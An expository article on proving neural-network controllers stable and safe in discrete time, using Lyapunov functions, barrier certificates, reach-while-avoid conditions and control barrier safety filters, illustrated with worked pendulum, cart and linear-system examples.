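# Proving learned controllers stable and safe with Lyapunov and barrier functions in discrete time

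## What is a learned controller, and what would it take to prove it safe?

A controller is a rule that reads the state of a machine and chooses what the machine does next, such as how hard a motor turns. In a learned controller, the rule comes from machine learning, usually as a neural network, instead of from an engineer's equations. Learned controllers often do very well in tests, but good test results don't guarantee safety, and people would like a guarantee for a car or a spacecraft. Control theory offers a way to get one by finding a second function, called a certificate, whose behaviour over a single time step implies something about everything the machine will do. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) surveys work that trains neural networks to serve as certificates too. The applications it lists include walking robots, a quadrotor flying through the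 turbulence of propeller wash, and groups of more than 1,000 agents.

### A pendulum steered in steps

The usual small example is an inverted pendulum, a rod with a weight at the top and a motor at the pivot that has to keep it upright. Its state x is a pair of numbers, the angle θ from upright (in radians) and the angular velocity ω. The action u is the motor's torque. Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, cut time into steps of 0.01 seconds and put a cap on the torque. Suppose the weight is 1 kg, the rod 1 m long, the friction slight and the cap 5 newton metres. If speed and acceleration stay constant within a step, the next state is

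θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + 0.01 ωₜ

ωₜ₊₁ = ωₜ + 0.01 (9.81 sin θₜ − 0.1 ωₜ + uₜ)

These two lines are the dynamics, written in general as xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ). The controller is a function π that maps a state to an action, for example π(x) = −20θ − 5ω, cut off at ±5. Substituting π into f gives the closed loop, g(x) = f(x, π(x)), in which each state determines the next. Applying g repeatedly from x₀ produces a trajectory. An equilibrium is a state x* that g leaves unchanged, so g(x*) = x*. The upright position at rest is an equilibrium as long as the controller outputs zero torque there.

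When the pendulum is at rest at angle θ from upright, gravity accelerates it outward by 9.81 sin θ, and the torque cap limits the motor's opposing acceleration to 5. Past about 31 degrees, gravity's acceleration exceeds that limit, so the pendulum falls whatever the controller does.

π can also be a neural network. The network passes the state through layers of units, and each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example ReLU(2x − 1) + 3, which stays at 3 until x reaches 0.5 and then rises with slope 2. A large ReLU network is also made of linear pieces joined at kinks, but it has far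 more pieces. Each unit is either on or off, so 32 units have 2³², or about 4 billion, on-off combinations, though most of them never occur when the network has only two inputs.

The weights usually come from reinforcement learning. An engineer writes down a reward, which for the pendulum might be minus the squared angle at each step. The algorithm then runs the system many times, often in simulation, and adjusts the weights to increase the total reward. This works well on many robots, but the algorithm optimises average performance over the states visited in training and does not require good behaviour at any particular state. According to *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021), the crucial guarantee such controllers still lacked was closed-loop stability.

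### Safety, liveness and stability

A safety property holds when no trajectory ever enters a bad state, such as a pendulum leaning more than 20 degrees. A liveness property holds when every trajectory eventually enters a good state, such as the pendulum being within a degree of upright. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) seek both for a spacecraft, which should reach its destination without breaking a speed limit. A safety violation is a finite run that ends in a bad state, so a single simulation can expose it. A liveness violation is an infinite run that never reaches a good state, and in general no simulation is long enough to show this, since a pendulum that has wobbled for an hour might still settle in the next minute.

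An equilibrium x* is stable if, for every distance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that any trajectory starting within δ of x* stays within ε of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if it is stable and nearby trajectories also converge to it. The hanging position of a frictionless pendulum is stable but not asymptotically stable, because after a small push the pendulum keeps swinging by the same small amount. Friction makes the position asymptotically stable because the pendulum then comes to rest there.

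Neither definition specifies how large δ is, which may matter most for a real machine. Researchers therefore study the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the closed loop converges to the equilibrium. Richards and colleagues estimated this region for a pendulum under a linear controller with capped torque by simulating a grid of starting states. From outside the region, the pendulum falls and does not recover. Starting inside the region does not guarantee safety. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) point out in *Neural Lyapunov Control* that a system can stray arbitrarily far before it returns to a stable equilibrium.

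Ruling that out requires a forward invariant set, a set S that the closed loop never leaves once inside, so g(x) is in S whenever x is. Limiting the angle alone is often not enough to make a set invariant. Suppose S contains every state with an angle of at most 0.35 radians, about 20 degrees. A pendulum at 0.35 radians that is moving outward at 1 radian per second will be at 0.36 one step later whatever the torque, because in this model torque changes the speed one step before it changes the angle. An invariant set has to exclude high outward speeds at large angles, so its shape depends on both the dynamics and the controller.

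### Why more testing does not settle it

Suppose an engineer simulates the pendulum from 10,000 random starts and every run succeeds. The engineer can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of starts fail. But a fleet of machines that starts up 10,000 times a day could still fail about three times a day, and the bound holds only for starts drawn in the same way as the tests. Dawson and colleagues likewise note that when a candidate certificate satisfies its conditions at every sampled state, the evidence for it is only statistical.

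A systematic grid of tests has gaps too, and a ReLU network can hide things in them. Add this term to the controller above:

600 [ReLU(θ − 0.165) − 2 ReLU(θ − 0.170) + ReLU(θ − 0.175)]

The bump is zero everywhere except between 0.165 and 0.175 radians, where it rises to a peak of 3 and falls back. Tests that release the pendulum at rest every 0.02 radians, at 0.16, 0.18 and so on, never start inside it. A run that crosses the bump at 1 radian per second changes speed by at most about 0.03 radians per second, which is easy to miss. But the controller pushes back too weakly to overcome gravity at the peak, while at the edges it pushes hard enough. At some angle in between, the two forces balance exactly, and a pendulum released at rest there, nearly 10 degrees from upright, never moves. The closed loop therefore has an unintended equilibrium, and liveness fails. Trained networks may seldom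 contain such a neat bump, but the tests cannot rule one out. That would also require a bound on how fast the function can change between tested points, and tests combined with such a bound begin to form a proof.

Another approach is to check all starting states at once instead of sampling them. Programs called verifiers can prove that a network's output meets some condition for every input in a given set. The simplest way to apply one to a controller is to unroll the closed loop, writing the state after T steps as g(g(…g(x₀)…)) with a fresh copy of the network for every step. Ten seconds of the pendulum's motion then takes 1,000 copies. If the controller has 32 units, the verifier must handle 32,000 of them, plus 1,000 copies of the dynamics. Mandal and colleagues note that verifying ReLU-type networks is NP-complete, which in practice means that the worst-case running time can grow exponentially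 with the number of units. The resulting proof covers only those ten seconds.

It takes less computation to go one step at a time, by computing a box that certainly contains every state reachable after one step, treating that box as the new starting set, and repeating. Li and colleagues describe how to do this for networks. But the boxes can grow even when the true reachable set does not. Suppose a closed loop rotates the state by 45 degrees at each step. The true set stays the same size, but a box with level sides around a tilted square must be √2 times as wide as the square, so after ten steps the box is 32 times as wide as at the start. Splitting the starting set into small pieces delays this growth, but the computation needed rises steeply with the number of state variables.

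A finite computation can prove something about all time if a later box happens to fall inside the starting box. The system then stays within the boxes already computed, so the union of those boxes is a forward invariant set.

### One step, checked at every state

Certificates are a direct way to prove that kind of result. Suppose a set S contains every starting state and no bad state, and g(x) lies in S for every x in S. Then x₀ is in S, so x₁ is in S, and by induction so is every later state. Checking a single step from each state in S is therefore enough to prove safety for all time. S is usually defined as the set of states where a function V is below some threshold.

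Stability requires a stronger condition on V. V must be zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and decrease at every step, V(g(x)) < V(x). By a theorem of Lyapunov's, the equilibrium is then asymptotically stable. Richards and colleagues note that it is enough to check the one-step decrease at every state in a set where V is below a threshold, without following V along whole trajectories. The inequality contains only one copy of the controller, compared with a thousand in the ten-second unrolling.

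In exchange, the inequality has to hold at all of the infinitely many states in the region, including those that tests would be unlikely to reach. A verifier can check this by bounding the expression over whole boxes of states at a time. Someone also has to find V, and failing to find it is only weak evidence against the controller, since the search method may be at fault. The proof also applies only to the model f, so it doesn't cover a real pendulum that has a heavier weight than the model assumes or a sticky bearing that the model leaves out.

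The idea is much older than neural networks. Lagrange stated that a mechanical system without friction is stable where its potential energy has a minimum, and Dirichlet proved it from the conservation of energy. According to Hatvani (2019), in *Aleksandr Lyapunov, the man who created the modern theory of stability*, Lyapunov showed in his 1892 doctoral thesis that the same proof works for any system of differential equations, provided one can find an "energy-like" function for it. There is still no general method for finding one; Hatvani cites a later Soviet mathematician, Yevgenii Barbashin, who thought it took a mixture of luck and art. Lyapunov's approach came into wide use in the early 1930s, according to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Lyapunov, Aleksandr Mikhailovich* (2008). Kalman and Bertram (1960), in *Control System Analysis and Design Via the “Second Method”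 of Lyapunov*, worked out the theory for systems that move in discrete steps and found that it needed only minor changes. In 2004 Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, did for safety roughly what Lyapunov had done for stability. They used a function that separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones, so the user doesn't have to compute the reachable states. Attempts to build Lyapunov functions out of neural networks go back at least to 2006, but the present line of work dates from the end of the 2010s. Richards and colleagues took a fixed controller in discrete time and trained a network to certify as much of its region of attraction as possible. Chang and colleagues trained the controller and the Lyapunov function together, in continuous time. They had a solver search the whole state region, apart from a tiny ball around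 the equilibrium, for violations of the Lyapunov conditions until it could prove that none remained. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) then extended this joint training to discrete time.

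## Why does a function that falls at every step prove stability?

Work on learned controllers often uses a version of Lyapunov's theorem with a fixed rate of decrease, as Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, do. Take a forward invariant set S that contains the equilibrium x*, and a number κ between 0 and 1. V has to satisfy:

V(x*) = 0

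V(x) > 0 at every other state in S

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x) at every state in S

Then every trajectory that starts in S converges to x*, so S lies inside the region of attraction. The last line is the decrease condition. With κ = 0.1, V has to lose at least a tenth of its value at every step.

### From one step to all of them

Start a trajectory at x₀ in S. Because S is forward invariant, every later state is also in S, and the decrease condition applies each time. So V(x₁) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x₀), then V(x₂) ≤ (1 − κ)²V(x₀), and in general

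V(xₜ) ≤ (1 − κ)ᵗ V(x₀).

The right-hand side shrinks to zero and V is never negative, so V(xₜ) goes to zero.

The bound V(xₜ) ≤ (1 − κ)ᵗV(x₀) implies that the state converges to x* if S lies in a closed, bounded box B and V is continuous on B, zero at x*, and positive everywhere else in B. For any distance ε > 0, let R be the part of B at least ε away from x*. R is closed and bounded, so the continuous function V has a smallest value m on R, and m is positive because V is zero only at x*. Once (1 − κ)ᵗV(x₀) drops below m, the state can no longer be in R, so it stays within ε of x*. This holds for every ε, which is the definition of convergence.

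We can also use m to prove stability, provided S contains a small ball around x*. Since V is continuous and zero at x*, it is below m everywhere within some distance δ of x*. A trajectory that starts within δ of x* keeps V below m forever, so it always stays less than ε from x*. The equilibrium is therefore asymptotically stable.

The box prevents the state from escaping to infinity. For example, let V(x) = x²/(1 + x⁴), which rises to ½ at x = 1 and then falls towards zero. If g halves every state with |x| < 1 and doubles all the others, V loses more than half its value at each step, but the trajectory from 1 goes to 2, 4, 8 and on to infinity. For convergence from every starting state, *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) therefore requires V to grow without limit as the state moves away from the origin.

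The proof worked without a continuous g only because of κ. If the condition is just V(g(x)) < V(x), the drops can shrink so quickly that V levels off above zero. For example, let V(x) = |x| on the states from 0 to 2, with g(x) = x/2 up to and including 1 and g(x) = (x + 1)/2 above 1. V falls everywhere except at zero, but the trajectory from 2 goes through 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125 and always stays above 1. This is possible because g jumps at 1. Bof and colleagues assume that g is continuous. The drop V(x) − V(g(x)) then has a positive minimum on any closed, bounded set that excludes x*, so V cannot level off above zero. A ReLU controller is continuous, but Grüne and Kellett (2014), in *ISS-Lyapunov Functions for Discontinuous Discrete-Time Systems*, point out that many control laws produce discontinuous closed loops, including model predictive control, which re-plans at every step.

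### What κ says about speed

With κ = 0.1, V is below 1% of its starting value after 44 steps, or 0.44 seconds for the pendulum with its steps of 0.01 seconds. The pendulum's state may shrink at a different rate. In his survey *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (2015), Kellett warns that an exponentially falling V does not imply an exponentially shrinking state. For example, under g(x) = x/(1 + |x|), a state that starts at x₀ = 1 moves to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and is still about 0.01 after 100 steps. But V(x) = exp(−1/|x|), with V(0) = 0, shrinks by a factor of e ≈ 2.718 at every step, because each step adds 1 to 1/|x|. This V is so flat near zero that a small change in the state can reduce it by a large factor.

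κ also changes when someone merely relabels V. If V falls by 10% per step then V² falls by 19%, and the closed loop is the same.

A speed for the state follows if V lies between two multiples of the squared distance from the equilibrium, c₁|x|² ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂|x|² (with x* placed at zero). Then c₁|xₜ|² ≤ V(xₜ) ≤ (1 − κ)ᵗ c₂|x₀|², and therefore

|xₜ| ≤ √(c₂/c₁) · (1 − κ)^(t/2) · |x₀|.

The factor √(c₂/c₁) limits how far the state may stray before it comes back, which often matters as much as the speed.

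### A quadratic certificate with numbers

When the closed loop is linear, g(x) = Ax for a fixed matrix A, and we can find V with algebra. In one such system, the state moves from (a, b) to (0.5a + b, 0.5b) at each step. The obvious candidate for V, the squared distance a² + b², fails because it rises from 1 to 1.25 when the state moves from (0, 1) to (1, 0.5).

Giving b more weight repairs this. Let V = a² + 4b². Along the trajectory (0, 1), (1, 0.5), (1, 0.25), (0.75, 0.125), V takes the values 4, 2, 1.25 and 0.625. To see that it falls from every state, subtract the present value from the next one:

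(0.5a + b)² + 4(0.5b)² − a² − 4b² = −0.75a² + ab − 2b² = −0.75(a − ⅔b)² − (5/3)b².

Both squares have negative coefficients, so the difference is negative unless a and b are both zero.

In matrix form, V(x) = xᵀPx, where P in the example is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 4, and V changes by xᵀ(AᵀPA − P)x in one step. V is positive away from zero if P is positive definite, meaning xᵀPx > 0 for every nonzero x. The decrease condition requires AᵀPA − P to be negative definite. In the example, this matrix has rows (−0.75, 0.5) and (0.5, −2), and V loses at least 34% of its value per step. Since V lies between |x|² and 4|x|², the distance from zero is at most twice its starting value, and this bound shrinks by about 19% per step.

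Nobody has to guess P. One picks any positive definite matrix Q and solves

AᵀPA − P = −Q,

which is a set of linear equations in the entries of P. Kellett credits Stein with the theorem that a positive definite solution exists exactly when the system is asymptotically stable. Bof and colleagues write the solution as an infinite sum. For Q equal to the identity matrix, it makes V(x) the total of |xₜ|² over the whole future trajectory from x. At (0, 1) that total is about 4.30. One step later the first term, 1, has dropped out of the sum, and V has fallen by exactly 1.

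The same P is useful for many nonlinear systems, because a smooth closed loop is nearly linear close to its equilibrium. The error of the linear approximation shrinks faster than the distance to the equilibrium. Bof and colleagues use this to prove that a quadratic V for the linear approximation is also a Lyapunov function for the nonlinear system in some neighbourhood. For the pendulum under π(x) = −20θ − 5ω, the matrix A near the upright position has eigenvalues of size about 0.975. These are below 1, so a quadratic certificate exists there. The proof doesn't give a useful size for the neighbourhood, and farther from upright the torque cap and the curve of sin θ make the linear approximation inaccurate.

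### Why continuous-time proofs do not carry over

For a differential equation, the decrease condition requires the instantaneous rate of change of V along the motion, ∇V(x) · dx/dt, to be negative. If a machine's motor sets its velocity, dx/dt = u, and the controller is u = −x, then dx/dt = −x. V = x² then changes at the rate −2x², so the machine is stable.

Suppose now that a computer reads x every h seconds and holds u constant in between. The state goes from x to x − hx = (1 − h)x, and V goes from x² to

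(1 − h)²x² = x² − 2hx² + h²x².

The continuous-time condition covers only the term −2hx². The term h²x² comes from overshooting and is larger in magnitude when h exceeds 2, so V falls only if h is between 0 and 2. At h = 1.5, the state lands on the other side of zero at half the distance, so V still falls. At h = 2, the state alternates between x and −x forever. At h = 2.5, each step multiplies the state by −1.5 and V by 2.25.

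A neural network takes time to compute an action, and *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* gives this as a reason to treat learned control as discrete. In the paper's experiments, methods built for continuous time did poorly on discrete-time systems.

In discrete time, V may have kinks, because the decrease condition compares two values of V and contains no derivative. According to *Lyapunov functions for Morse-Smale synchronisation diffeomorphisms* (2025), discrete-time Lyapunov functions only have to be continuous. For the linear example above, V = |a| + 3|b| also works, although it has a kink along both axes. Its next value is at most 0.5|a| + |b| + 1.5|b| = 0.5|a| + 2.5|b|, which is no more than five sixths of V. In *Computation of Continuous and Piecewise Affine Lyapunov Functions for Discrete-Time Systems*, Li, Hafstein and Kellett (2015) build V from flat pieces over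 a mesh of triangles (or their higher-dimensional counterparts). They regard such functions as particularly well suited to discrete time because kinks are allowed.

### When a step jumps out of the checked region

The theorem assumes a forward invariant set, so a stability proof must also provide one. The natural candidate is a sublevel set, the states where V is below a threshold ρ, since a falling V stays below ρ. In continuous time, a trajectory can leave a piece of this set only by crossing its boundary, where V equals ρ, and it can't reach that boundary while V is falling. In discrete time, the state can jump across the boundary in a single step, so this argument doesn't apply.

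Suppose a verifier checks the box B = [−1, 1], and V(x) = x² inside it. Outside the box, V first keeps rising but later dips, so that V(3) = 0.1. Let g(x) = x/2 for x below 0.85, and let the controller switch modes at 0.85, so that g(x) = 3 for x from 0.85 to 1. In the step from 0.9 to 3, V falls from 0.81 to 0.1. The decrease condition holds at every state in the box with κ = 0.75, so the check succeeds. But the check doesn't cover the state 3, and if g(3) = 3 the system stays there forever. The states 0.9 and 3 both belong to the sublevel set V < 0.9, but they lie in separate pieces of it, and the step jumps over the states between them where V is at least 0.9.

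The remedy is to count only the part of the sublevel set inside the box, and to check where each step lands. Define

S = {x in B : V(x) < ρ}

and require two things of every x in S:

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) is in B.

S is then forward invariant. For any x in S, the check on landing places ensures that the next state g(x) is in B, and V(g(x)) ≤ V(x) < ρ, so g(x) is also in S. In the example, the step from 0.9 now fails the check. The largest threshold that passes is ρ = 0.85² = 0.7225, and S consists of the states between −0.85 and 0.85, all of which converge to zero.

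Yang and colleagues define their certified set this way, and Li and colleagues repeat the construction in their 2026 tutorial. Bof and colleagues leave out the landing check in their proof of Lyapunov's theorem. They take the part of a sublevel set inside a ball and infer from the falling V alone that trajectories stay in it. Their theorem is still correct because they assume a continuous g with g(x*) = x*, so a state close enough to x* cannot jump far. But they give no number for "close enough", and an engineer needs one to certify a particular region.

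If g is continuous and the sublevel set is a single connected piece wholly inside the box, no state in the set can jump out of it. A continuous function maps a connected set to a connected set, so the image of the sublevel set is connected. The image contains x*, and V is below ρ everywhere on it, so it lies in the same piece. This argument fails if V dips in several separate places, or if the sublevel set reaches the wall of the box. As an example of the second case, suppose V(x) is x² for negative x and x²/4 for positive x, and g(x) is −1.5x for negative x and x/2 for positive x. Both functions are continuous, and V falls by at least 43% at every step. But −0.9 goes to 1.35, outside the box [−1, 1], while V drops from 0.81 to about 0.46.

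Earlier methods for neural certificates kept ρ below the smallest value of V on the edge of the box. In this example that value is 0.25, which certifies the states between −0.5 and 1. Checking where each step lands allows ρ = 4/9, which extends the certified set down to −0.667. Yang and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which each step shrinks the state by 10%, the box is a square with sides of length 2, and V is the squared distance from the origin. The older method certifies only the circle that fits inside the square, with area 3.14, whereas theirs certifies the whole square, with area 4. They also object that the older method requires V to decrease over the entire box, including states it never certifies, which makes the certificate harder to train.

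### Leaving out a small ball around the equilibrium

Near the equilibrium x*, both sides of the decrease condition approach zero, so even a tiny error in a computed bound can hide the difference between them. Many methods therefore don't check the condition inside a ball of radius ε around x*. Li, Hafstein and Kellett let q be the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance from x*. If q is above 1, a state inside the ball can jump as far out as qε, so the ball of radius qε must also fit inside the checked region, and V must be lower in that larger ball than on the region's edge.

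If the decrease condition leaves out the ball, the theorem proves convergence only to a neighbourhood of the equilibrium. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* requires V to fall by at least a fixed amount ζ at every state outside the ball. A trajectory then reaches the ball within V(x₀)/ζ steps, rounded up, because otherwise V would become negative. It may leave again, but if the ball is small enough, the trajectory then stays inside a small sublevel set around the ball and keeps coming back. The paper shows that a small enough ε makes the neighbourhood as small as one likes. A neighbourhood of a millimetre would be precise enough for a hovering drone.

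A second certificate can recover full convergence. *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025) uses a quadratic function to prove convergence from a small ellipsoid around the equilibrium, and a neural network W to cover the states further out. W must fall by at least ε per step wherever its value is between two levels w₁ and w₂, and every state with W at most w₁ must be in the ellipsoid. Each next state must also lie in the checked domain. A trajectory that starts between the two levels therefore enters the ellipsoid within about (w₂ − w₁)/ε steps, and the quadratic function proves that it then converges to the equilibrium.

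### Does a stable system always have a certificate?

A converse theorem starts from stability and proves that a Lyapunov function V exists. According to Kellett, mathematicians had largely settled this question of existence for differential equations by the end of the 1950s, and Gordon later derived the first converse theorems for discrete time.

One case has a short proof. Suppose x* is at zero and trajectories shrink exponentially, so that |xₜ| ≤ k e^(−λt)|x₀| for some positive k and λ. Bof and colleagues add up the squared distances over the next N states, starting with the present one:

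V(x) = |x₀|² + |x₁|² + … + |x_{N−1}|², with x₀ = x.

One step later the sum has lost its first term and gained a new last one, so

V(g(x)) − V(x) = |x_N|² − |x₀|².

This is negative when N is large enough that every trajectory is closer to zero after N steps than at the start. In the linear example, N = 3 is enough. Starting from (0, 1), the sum is 1 + 1.25 + 1.0625 = 3.3125, and one step later it falls to about 2.89.

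The formula also shows why the theorem rarely helps in finding V. Choosing N requires knowing k and λ, and anyone who knows those already knows that the system is stable. Evaluating V at a state requires running the closed loop for N steps, so a proof about V requires the unrolling that certificates were meant to avoid. Kellett compares converse theorems to Shannon's theorem on noisy channels, which guarantees that a good code exists without supplying it. Li, Hafstein and Kellett, however, use the formulas to compute the values of V at the corners of their mesh from trajectories of finite length. They then interpolate linearly between the corners and check whether the resulting function falls.

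For a continuous g, Kellett reports the stronger theorem that asymptotic stability guarantees a smooth V that shrinks by a factor of e at every step. Requiring a fixed κ therefore excludes no stable system in principle, but it can exclude one if V must come from a narrow family. For example, when g(x) = x/(1 + |x|), the function x² falls at every step, but the percentage decrease approaches zero as x does. No κ therefore satisfies the decrease condition for x², but some κ does for exp(−1/|x|).

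The family also limits how much of the region of attraction a certificate can cover. Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2026), in *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems*, note that quadratic and other fixed forms may certify only part of it, particularly when the state is constrained. The sum of |xₜ|² over the whole trajectory from x, written W(x), can describe the region exactly. If trajectories near the equilibrium shrink exponentially, W is finite inside the region and infinite outside it. It also satisfies the one-step equation W(x) = |x|² + W(g(x)), which one can try to solve without following trajectories. Serry and colleagues say that solving such equations on a grid takes a lot of computation, works only with few state variables, and leaves errors of unknown size. They instead train a neural network to satisfy a related equation, then verify the result, because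 an approximate solution is not a certificate by itself.

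## How can a function prove that a system avoids danger and reaches its goal?

A machine can be safe without ever settling down. A drone that patrols in circles has no equilibrium to converge to, so a Lyapunov function is no use for it, but it still must not hit a wall. A barrier function h covers this case. It is at least zero at every starting state and negative at every unsafe state, and it satisfies

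h(g(x)) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x) at every state with h(x) ≥ 0,

where γ is a fixed number above 0 and no larger than 1.

Safety follows by induction. At the start, h(x₀) ≥ 0. If h(xₜ) ≥ 0, then h(xₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − γ)h(xₜ), which is also nonnegative because neither factor is negative. So h never becomes negative along the trajectory, which therefore never enters an unsafe state. The states with h ≥ 0 form a forward invariant set.

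### A cart in front of a wall

Suppose a cart is d metres from a wall and moves towards it at v metres per step. It cannot reverse, and its controller can change v by at most 1 per step:

dₜ₊₁ = dₜ − vₜ

vₜ₊₁ = max(vₜ − uₜ, 0), with u between −1 and 1.

The unsafe states are those with d < 0. Let the controller always brake fully, so u = 1, and try

h = d − v − v²/2.

If v is at least 1, one step of braking raises h by ½. If v is below 1, the cart stops and h rises by v²/2. So h never falls, and the barrier condition holds for every γ. Since h is negative whenever d is, a braking cart that starts with d ≥ v + v²/2 never hits the wall.

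At v = 3, this certifies braking from 7.5 metres. The cart needs only 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 metres, so the certificate leaves out some safe states. The usual continuous-time formula for braking distance, v²/2, gives 4.5 metres, but from there the cart crashes on its second step because it covers 3 metres before the brakes affect its position.

With γ = 1, the barrier condition only requires h to stay non-negative. A smaller γ also limits how quickly h can fall. With γ = 0.2, for example, h loses at most a fifth of its value per step. For a fixed controller, this limit doesn't change which sets one can certify, because a function that is 1 on a forward invariant set and −1 elsewhere satisfies the condition for every γ. If the inequality also holds where h is negative, a system pushed out of the safe set at least moves back toward it. With γ = 0.2, a machine that a gust has pushed to h = −1 has h ≥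 −0.8 after one step and h ≥ −0.64 after two.

A Lyapunov function directly yields a barrier function. If V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) on a forward invariant set where V < ρ, let h = ρ − V. Then h(g(x)) ≥ κρ + (1 − κ)h(x), which is stronger than the barrier condition with γ = κ. A barrier function does not in general yield a Lyapunov function, since h may rise and fall forever as long as it stays non-negative.

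### Checking more than the boundary

In continuous time, it is enough to check a barrier function h where h = 0. A discrete step can jump over that boundary, so in discrete time the check must cover the whole set where h ≥ 0. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song et al., 2026) states both versions, using γ = 1 for discrete time, and proves in the proof-checking language Lean that each one implies safety. If the check covers only some domain, the paper's theorem applies to a trajectory only while it stays there. Proving that the set where h ≥ 0 is forward invariant requires a domain that contains the whole set.

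In their system, a language model proposes a formula for the certificate and, where needed, one for the controller. Automatic solvers or Lean must then prove every condition exactly. The system solved 81 of 105 benchmark problems, which include both stability and safety problems, some in continuous time and some in discrete time. The model's first proposals, made without feedback, solved 63 of the 81. The certificates are formulas that a person can read, not neural networks.

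A discrete-time proof also covers only the start and end of each step. A robot that moves 2 metres per step could pass through a wall half a metre thick even though h ≥ 0 at both ends of the step. Engineers can address this by shortening the steps or by enlarging the unsafe set by the distance the machine can cover during a step.

### Reaching a goal in a bounded number of steps

A barrier function would happily certify a spacecraft that never goes anywhere. In a reach-while-avoid task, the system has to reach a goal set in finite time without ever entering an unsafe set. Mandal and colleagues prove both with a single function V. For some numbers α > β and ε > 0, it has to satisfy:

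V(x) ≤ β at every starting state

V(x) ≥ α at every unsafe state

V(x) − V(g(x)) ≥ ε at every non-goal state with V(x) ≤ β

V also needs a lower bound c, so that V(x) ≥ c everywhere.

Start a trajectory at x₀ outside the goal. V(x₀) is at most β, so the last condition applies and V(x₁) ≤ β − ε. If x₁ is not in the goal either, the condition applies again and V(x₂) ≤ β − 2ε. As long as the trajectory has not yet been in the goal before step t,

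V(xₜ) ≤ β − tε.

This proves safety up to and including the step of arrival, because V stays at or below β and every unsafe state has V ≥ α > β. It also proves arrival. V(xₜ) can't be below c, so c ≤ β − tε, which rearranges to

t ≤ (β − c)/ε.

The trajectory therefore enters the goal within (β − c)/ε steps. Like κ in the stability proof, the fixed amount ε keeps V from levelling off before the trajectory gets there.

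A simple example is g(x) = 0.8x with V(x) = |x|. The goal is |x| ≤ 1, the starting states have |x| ≤ 3, and the unsafe states have |x| ≥ 4, so β = 3, α = 4 and c = 0. Each step reduces V by 0.2|x|, which is more than 0.2 at every state outside the goal, so ε = 0.2 works. The bound is 3/0.2 = 15 steps. The true worst case is 5 steps. The slowest trajectories start at 3 or −3, and from 3 the states are 2.4, 1.92, 1.536, 1.229 and 0.983.

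The bound is loose because it assumes every step reduces V by only 0.2, the smallest fall, although the first step from 3 reduces V by 0.6. It also counts the steps needed for V to reach 0, although the goal begins at 1. A different V gives a much tighter bound. Let V(x) be the logarithm of |x| to base 1.25, with every value below −1 replaced by −1. Outside the goal, V then falls by exactly 1 per step. Now β is about 4.92, α is about 6.21 and c is −1, so the bound is about 5.92 steps. Because the number of steps must be whole, the system needs at most 5, which is the true worst case.

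Trained certificates can give much looser bounds. In their spacecraft experiments, Mandal and colleagues set β = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁷. They also fixed V at −10 on the goal, which is one of the techniques that make their harder tasks tractable. If −10 is also the lowest value of V, the bound on arrival time is 110 million steps. In their simulations of controllers with at least 16 units per layer, docking took 50 to 59 steps on average. The certificate still proves that the spacecraft arrives, but the bound is too loose for planning a mission.

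The proof also covers the trajectory only until it reaches the goal, because the decrease condition leaves out goal states. If the g in the example sent 0.5 to 10, V would still satisfy all three conditions. Mandal and colleagues define the task as avoiding unsafe states at all times, which is slightly more than these conditions prove unless the run ends at the goal. A fourth condition could cover the rest of the run by requiring that from every goal state with V(x) ≤ β, the next state also has V ≤ β. The trajectory then stays safe forever, and whenever it leaves the goal it returns within the same number of steps.

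Mandal and colleagues count every position too far from the target as unsafe, so the conditions already rule out a jump out of the checked region. The proof therefore doesn't need the separate check on where each step lands that stability proofs use.

### Letting the controller choose

So far each certificate has judged one fixed controller. If the controller is a large network, that network appears in the inequality, and every retraining invalidates the proof. A control barrier function avoids this by asking only whether some safe action exists. Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, extended the idea from continuous to discrete time and used it to steer a simulated two-legged robot among moving obstacles. In its usual form, the condition is that for every state x with h(x) ≥ 0 there is an allowed action u with

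h(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x).

Any controller that always picks such an action is safe, by the same induction as before. This makes it possible to wrap an unproved network in a safety filter. At each step the network proposes an action π(x), and the filter picks the allowed action closest to it that satisfies the inequality:

minimise |u − π(x)|² subject to h(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x).

If the network's proposed action is safe, the filter does not change it. Engineers can retrain the network as often as they like because the proof doesn't depend on the network.

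For the cart, h = d − v − v²/2 is a control barrier function, since full braking always satisfies the condition. Suppose the cart is 10 metres from the wall at v = 2, so h = 6, and the network commands an increase in speed to 3. With γ = 1, the filter allows this. With γ = 0.5, h must be at least 3 after the step, so the filter limits the new speed to 2.32. With γ = 0.1, it slows the cart to 1.49. A small γ therefore makes the cart brake early, while a large one lets it drive fast until it has to brake hard.

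The distance alone, h = d, is not a control barrier function for this cart, because at d = 1 and v = 3 the next distance is −2 whatever the controller does. A filter built on h = d would work normally until the cart reached a state like this, where no action is safe. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still describes constructing a valid function for a nonlinear system with limited inputs as an open problem.

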